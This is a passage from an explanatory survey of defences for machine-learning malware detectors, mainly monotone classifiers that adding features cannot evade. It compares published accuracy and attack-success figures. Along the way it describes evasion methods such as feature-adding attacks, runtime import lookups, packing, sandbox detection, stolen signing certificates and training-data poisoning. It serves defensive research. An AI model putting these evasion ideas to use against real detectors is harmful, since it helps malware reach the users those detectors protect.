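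The filter relies on many attacks stopping as soon as the detector calls an app benign. The altered app then lies just across the decision boundary between benign and malicious verdicts, and a small change can move it back. A substitute network copies the detector and supplies the gradients for these changes. After each change, the filter records how poorly the original verdict now fits. A random forest uses these records to decide whether someone has altered the app. Across 15 combinations of attack and detector, the filter had an average F1 score of 92.9.

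Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the filter on examples from the same attacks, and no attacker tried to adapt to it. They do discuss an attacker who keeps altering an app after it first evades the detector, to move it further from the boundary. They argue that this attacker would have little to go on, since the detector would return "benign" every time, and that further changes might break the app. But an attacker with a substitute detector can also use the malware probability it outputs. MalGAN's generator, for example, can keep lowering that probability after a sample has passed, so its outputs may lie well beyond the boundary. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is more likely to miss altered apps that the detector classifies as benign with high confidence.

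## Detectors whose score cannot fall when features are added

REPLICANT's hardened detectors failed once the attacker had new gadgets, because they had learned to withstand only the kinds of additions in their training examples. A monotone detector's malware score never falls when a program gains a feature, so malware that it flags in its original form stays flagged even if the attacker adds features that nobody has tried before. The defender gets this protection without running attacks or collecting adversarial examples, but the detector usually catches less ordinary malware.

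### From reachable sets to a monotone rule

An attacker who may add any feature can turn a malware vector *m* into any vector that has at least *m*'s 1s. If *m* ≤ *x* means that *x* has a 1 wherever *m* does, the reachable set is:

$$S(m)=\{x : m\le x\}$$

Suppose a detector is safe against unlimited addition for all the malware it catches, *m*<sub>1</sub> to *m*<sub>*n*</sub>. It must then flag every vector in the union of their reachable sets:

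$$U=S(m_1)\cup S(m_2)\cup\dots\cup S(m_n)$$

The rule that flags exactly the vectors in *U* is monotone. Any vector it flags has all the features of at least one of these malware samples. Adding features doesn't remove any of those, so the new vector is also in *U*.

*U* already contains all the malware the original detector catches, so any vectors that detector flags outside *U* are false alarms. The rule therefore catches the same malware with no more false alarms than the original detector. A defender who wants safety against unlimited addition loses nothing in principle by considering only monotone rules, but still has to find a good one without having seen all the malware.

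Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove a more general result for any set of permitted changes. A monotone model is safe if none of those changes can lower a feature that it uses. Conversely, any safe detector is equivalent to a monotone model applied to recalculated features.

In the earlier four-feature example, the reachable set is all the vectors that contain *a*, so the monotone rule is "flag if *a* is present". Retraining produced the same rule, but only after three successful attacks. The rule falsely flags every benign program that has *a*, which is all 90 of them. If all the malware also had *b*, the rule would be "flag if *a* and *b* are present", and it would falsely flag only the 40 benign programs that have both.

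The accuracy lost by requiring monotonicity therefore depends on how often a benign program has every feature of some malware sample. When one does, no monotone detector can flag that sample without also flagging the program. Herzog and colleagues apparently found this overlap for 32% of their Android malware when the detector used 10,000 features. The share fell to 14% with 100,000 features and to 3% with every feature the detector could extract.

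### Building the constraint into training

Forbidding negative weights in a linear model ensures that adding features cannot lower its score. In the earlier example, the attacker evaded detection by adding four features of weight −1. Without negative weights, those features would contribute nothing to the program's score, which would stay above the threshold.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman et al., 2018) prevents added features from lowering the score by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. Benign programs still influence the model because they determine how high the threshold has to be.

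A neural network needs non-negative weights in every layer and activation functions that never decrease. When Herzog and colleagues restricted only the output layer of DeepDrebin, Pierazzi and colleagues' greedy attack still evaded it every time, because the earlier layers could turn an added feature into a smaller signal. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports the same problem in a detector that classifies graphs of a program's function calls. The detector resisted added code only when both of its networks had non-negative weights.

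*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) used decision trees from the XGBoost library. When one of these trees splits programs by a feature, those that have the feature can't receive a lower score than those that lack it. The same limit applies to all later splits below it. The detector adds up the scores of many such trees, so adding a feature to a program can't lower its total score.

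The constraint excludes some useful rules. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) gives the example of a rule that flags programs with features *A* and *B* but not *C*. An attacker can evade this rule by adding *C*, so a monotone detector can't use it, however accurate the rule is on ordinary programs.

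### What the first monotone detectors gave up

A detector that flags every program is monotone too, so resistance to attack has to be weighed against the detection and false alarm rates.

Incer and colleagues used 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. They checked which of 13 categories of features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. They kept imported libraries, for example, because adding an import is trivial but removing one may break the malware. They dropped network addresses, which attackers can change freely. This left about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

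The researchers also rewrote some features so that adding them could not lower the score. A trusted company's signature is evidence that a program is benign, so they recorded the absence of a signature instead. An attacker can remove a signature, which raises the score, but is unlikely to obtain one. They then trained detectors at five points in time and tested each on the programs scanned immediately afterwards.

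Fleshman and colleagues trained two models on two million files. One looked for particular six-byte sequences, and the other, MalConv, read a file's raw bytes. The researchers attacked both by adding an unused section to malicious files and filling it with benign-looking content.

| Detector | Malware detected, ordinary version | Malware detected, monotone version | Attack success, ordinary version | Attack success, monotone version |
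|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues' trees | 74.6% | 61.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fleshman and colleagues' byte sequences | 98.7% | 88.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Fleshman and colleagues' MalConv | 97.2% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 0.6% |

Incer and colleagues' ordinary detector wrongly flagged 0.9% of benign programs, and their monotone detector wrongly flagged 1.0%. The monotone detector's detection rate was 13 percentage points lower, a loss the researchers call the cost of security. But the ordinary detector had twice as many features, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from the monotonicity constraint and how much from the missing features.

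Fleshman and colleagues don't report false alarm rates, but their other figures imply that each of the four versions wrongly flagged between 7% and 10% of benign files, far too many for an antivirus product. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but also detection rates.

The 0.6% against MalConv should have been zero. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a padding value, which slightly raised the score after training. Adding a section to the file replaced some of this padding and so lowered the score. *Mal2GCN* cites later studies that also evaded the non-negative version of MalConv by appending bytes. The guarantee holds only if additions to the program never lower any of the values that the detector reads.

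A monotone detector doesn't need retraining to withstand added features, but like any other detector, it needs retraining to keep up with new malware. The version of Incer and colleagues' detector trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57.1% of the malware scanned immediately afterwards, but only 44.3% of the malware from June 2014, and its false alarm rate more than quadrupled.

### Running two detectors side by side

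A defender can recover much of the detection lost with a monotone detector by also running an ordinary one and flagging any program that either detector flags. Incer and colleagues combined a monotone detector that caught 56% of the malware with an ordinary one that caught 69%. The combination caught 73%, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. An attacker who adds features can get the extra 17% past the ordinary detector, but the monotone detector still catches the 56%.

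Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus product in late 2018, citing Incer and colleagues' research. Its monotone models run in the cloud alongside ordinary ones, and another model combines their results. Microsoft acknowledges that the monotone models catch less malware overall, but says one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else catches. Microsoft doesn't publish false alarm rates or say how much of this malware contained features that attackers had added deliberately.

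### Where the results stand in 2026

Herzog and colleagues published the most thorough comparison in November 2026. They trained detectors on Android apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them from July 2022 to December 2024. They ran five attacks that assumed different levels of knowledge about the detector, each able to insert up to 100 gadgets into an app. None evaded a monotone detector. The strongest attack, a greedy one with full access to the detector, almost always evaded the ordinary versions.

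| Detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version | Success of greedy attack on ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% |
| New design, 10,000 features | 42.9 | 35.0 | 97.1% |
| New design, all features | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% |

The monotone version in the last row is MalSets, the proposed detector. Its text encoder turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, so it can handle features that first appeared after training. A small network converts each list into 200 values, and MalSets keeps the largest value at each of the 200 positions across all the app's features. An added feature can raise a maximum but can't lower it. Averaging would let ordinary entries dilute suspicious ones, as in the earlier example of AutoRobust's detector. Only the final layer of MalSets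 needs non-negative weights, so the rest of the network can also learn negative ones.

The constrained MalSets scored slightly higher than the ordinary DeepDrebin, but 20% lower than its own unconstrained version. The constraint lowered the older designs' scores by more, between 23% for the linear model and 65% for DeepDrebin. DeepDrebin's result is especially poor compared with Kouzemtchenko's in 2018, when nearly the same network, tested on an older collection of Android apps, missed only 6.29% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.75% of benign apps. That test was probably much easier, because Kouzemtchenko used all 545,333 features and doesn't mention testing on apps newer than the training data.

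Herzog and colleagues also compared monotone detectors with retraining. From January 2022, the attacker altered all new malware with the greedy attack, and the altered apps entered the monthly updates correctly labeled as malware. Retraining helped some ordinary detectors, cutting the attack's success rate from 100% to 26.0% against DRMD and from 96.5% to 24.5% against the unconstrained version of MalSets. The rate stayed at 100% against the linear model.

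Under this attack, the unconstrained version's F1 score was 36.7, close to MalSets' 38.4. It fell to 30.3, while MalSets' score stayed the same, when the attacker kept altering each app until the detector classified it as benign with enough confidence that it was unlikely to be selected for labelling. These results may overstate the benefit of retraining, since REPLICANT's learned attacker often evaded detectors that had hardened against the greedy attack. However, the unconstrained version is the better detector if few attackers add features.

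For Windows malware, Gimenez and colleagues found that the choice of features mattered more than the monotone constraint. They ran eight attacks on detectors that used the EMBER feature list. At least one attack evaded monotone gradient-boosted trees for 26.5% of the malware, compared with 25.0% for ordinary trees. EMBER includes the share of a file that each byte value makes up, which falls when other bytes are added.

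No attack evaded the monotone trees when they used 40 features chosen because attackers would find them hard to reduce. But those trees ranked a random malicious program above a random benign one only 76.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% for ordinary trees using the same features. The ordinary trees had no guarantee but still resisted 99.0% of the attacks, so they would have been the better choice for many defenders.

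Other certified detectors guarantee their verdicts only against attacks up to a certain size. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that classifies 50 randomly altered copies of a program's features and takes a majority vote. When the vote is clear enough, the detector calculates how far an attacker could change the features without changing the verdict. This guarantee can cover removed features as well as added ones, but it doesn't extend beyond the calculated distance, and MalGAN changed hundreds of features per program in some experiments.

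### Attackers who remove, hide or replace features

The guarantee fails if an attacker can change a feature from 1 to 0. Windows malware can do this to import-table features by looking up a function while running instead of listing it in the file. Incer and colleagues considered this swap easy and merged the two kinds of import into one feature, but they could do so only because they also had records of what each program did in a sandbox. In a detector that uses only the import table, the swap would still change the feature to 0.

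Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program, can hide many features at once. Fleshman and colleagues leave it out of their study and suggest running packed programs to observe what they do. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the constraint to logs of a running program, so that extra harmless activity can't lower the score. But malware that detects the sandbox and stays inactive would still produce a log without the evidence.

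Attackers can also replace one feature with another, as AutoRobust's attacker did with file names. In an example from Gimenez and colleagues, malware calls CreateFileEx instead of CreateFile. This raises one function's count and lowers the other's, but a feature that counts both together stays the same. Their system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Using EMBER features, it resisted 96.0% of attacks, compared with 71.5% for a monotone network without the combinations. It has no guarantee against replacements missing from its examples.

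Some assumptions about what attackers can't do may also be wrong. Microsoft reports that criminals have impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted certificates for signing malware. Incer and colleagues counted a signature only if its signer had at least 100 benign programs and no malware in the training data, which would exclude most newly obtained certificates. A certificate stolen from one of those signers would still lower the malware score.

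The guarantee doesn't cover malware that the detector misses in its original form. Incer and colleagues' detector missed 38% of unmodified malware, and those attackers had no need to add anything. Herzog and colleagues also warn that monotonicity doesn't protect the training data. An attacker who planted suspicious features in benign programs could train the detector to ignore those features.

### Why MalGAN's result doesn't carry over

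Hu and Tan attacked detectors that could treat added features as evidence of benign software. MalGAN combines its additions with the original vector using OR, so the altered vector *m*′ always has every feature of *m*. For a monotone detector with score *f*, it follows that:

$$f(m')\ge f(m)$$

Adding features can't lower this kind of detector's score, no matter what the generator has learned or how many times the attacker retrains it. The substitute detector might wrongly estimate that adding some feature lowers the score, but adding it wouldn't get the malware past the real detector.

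Apparently no one has published a test of MalGAN against a monotone detector. Incer et al. and Herzog et al. cite MalGAN but don't run it. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* comes closest. It uses MalGAN to attack PDF detectors in a study of features that malware has to keep, but a detector that uses such features isn't necessarily monotone.

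A test could still reveal mistakes in how a detector handles its input, such as MalConv's padding. It would also show how much accuracy a detector loses by having the guarantee on Hu and Tan's data, where their random forest originally caught about 95% of the malware. With only 160 common API functions as features, many benign programs may use every function that a small malicious program does, and a monotone detector would have to flag those programs or miss the malware.
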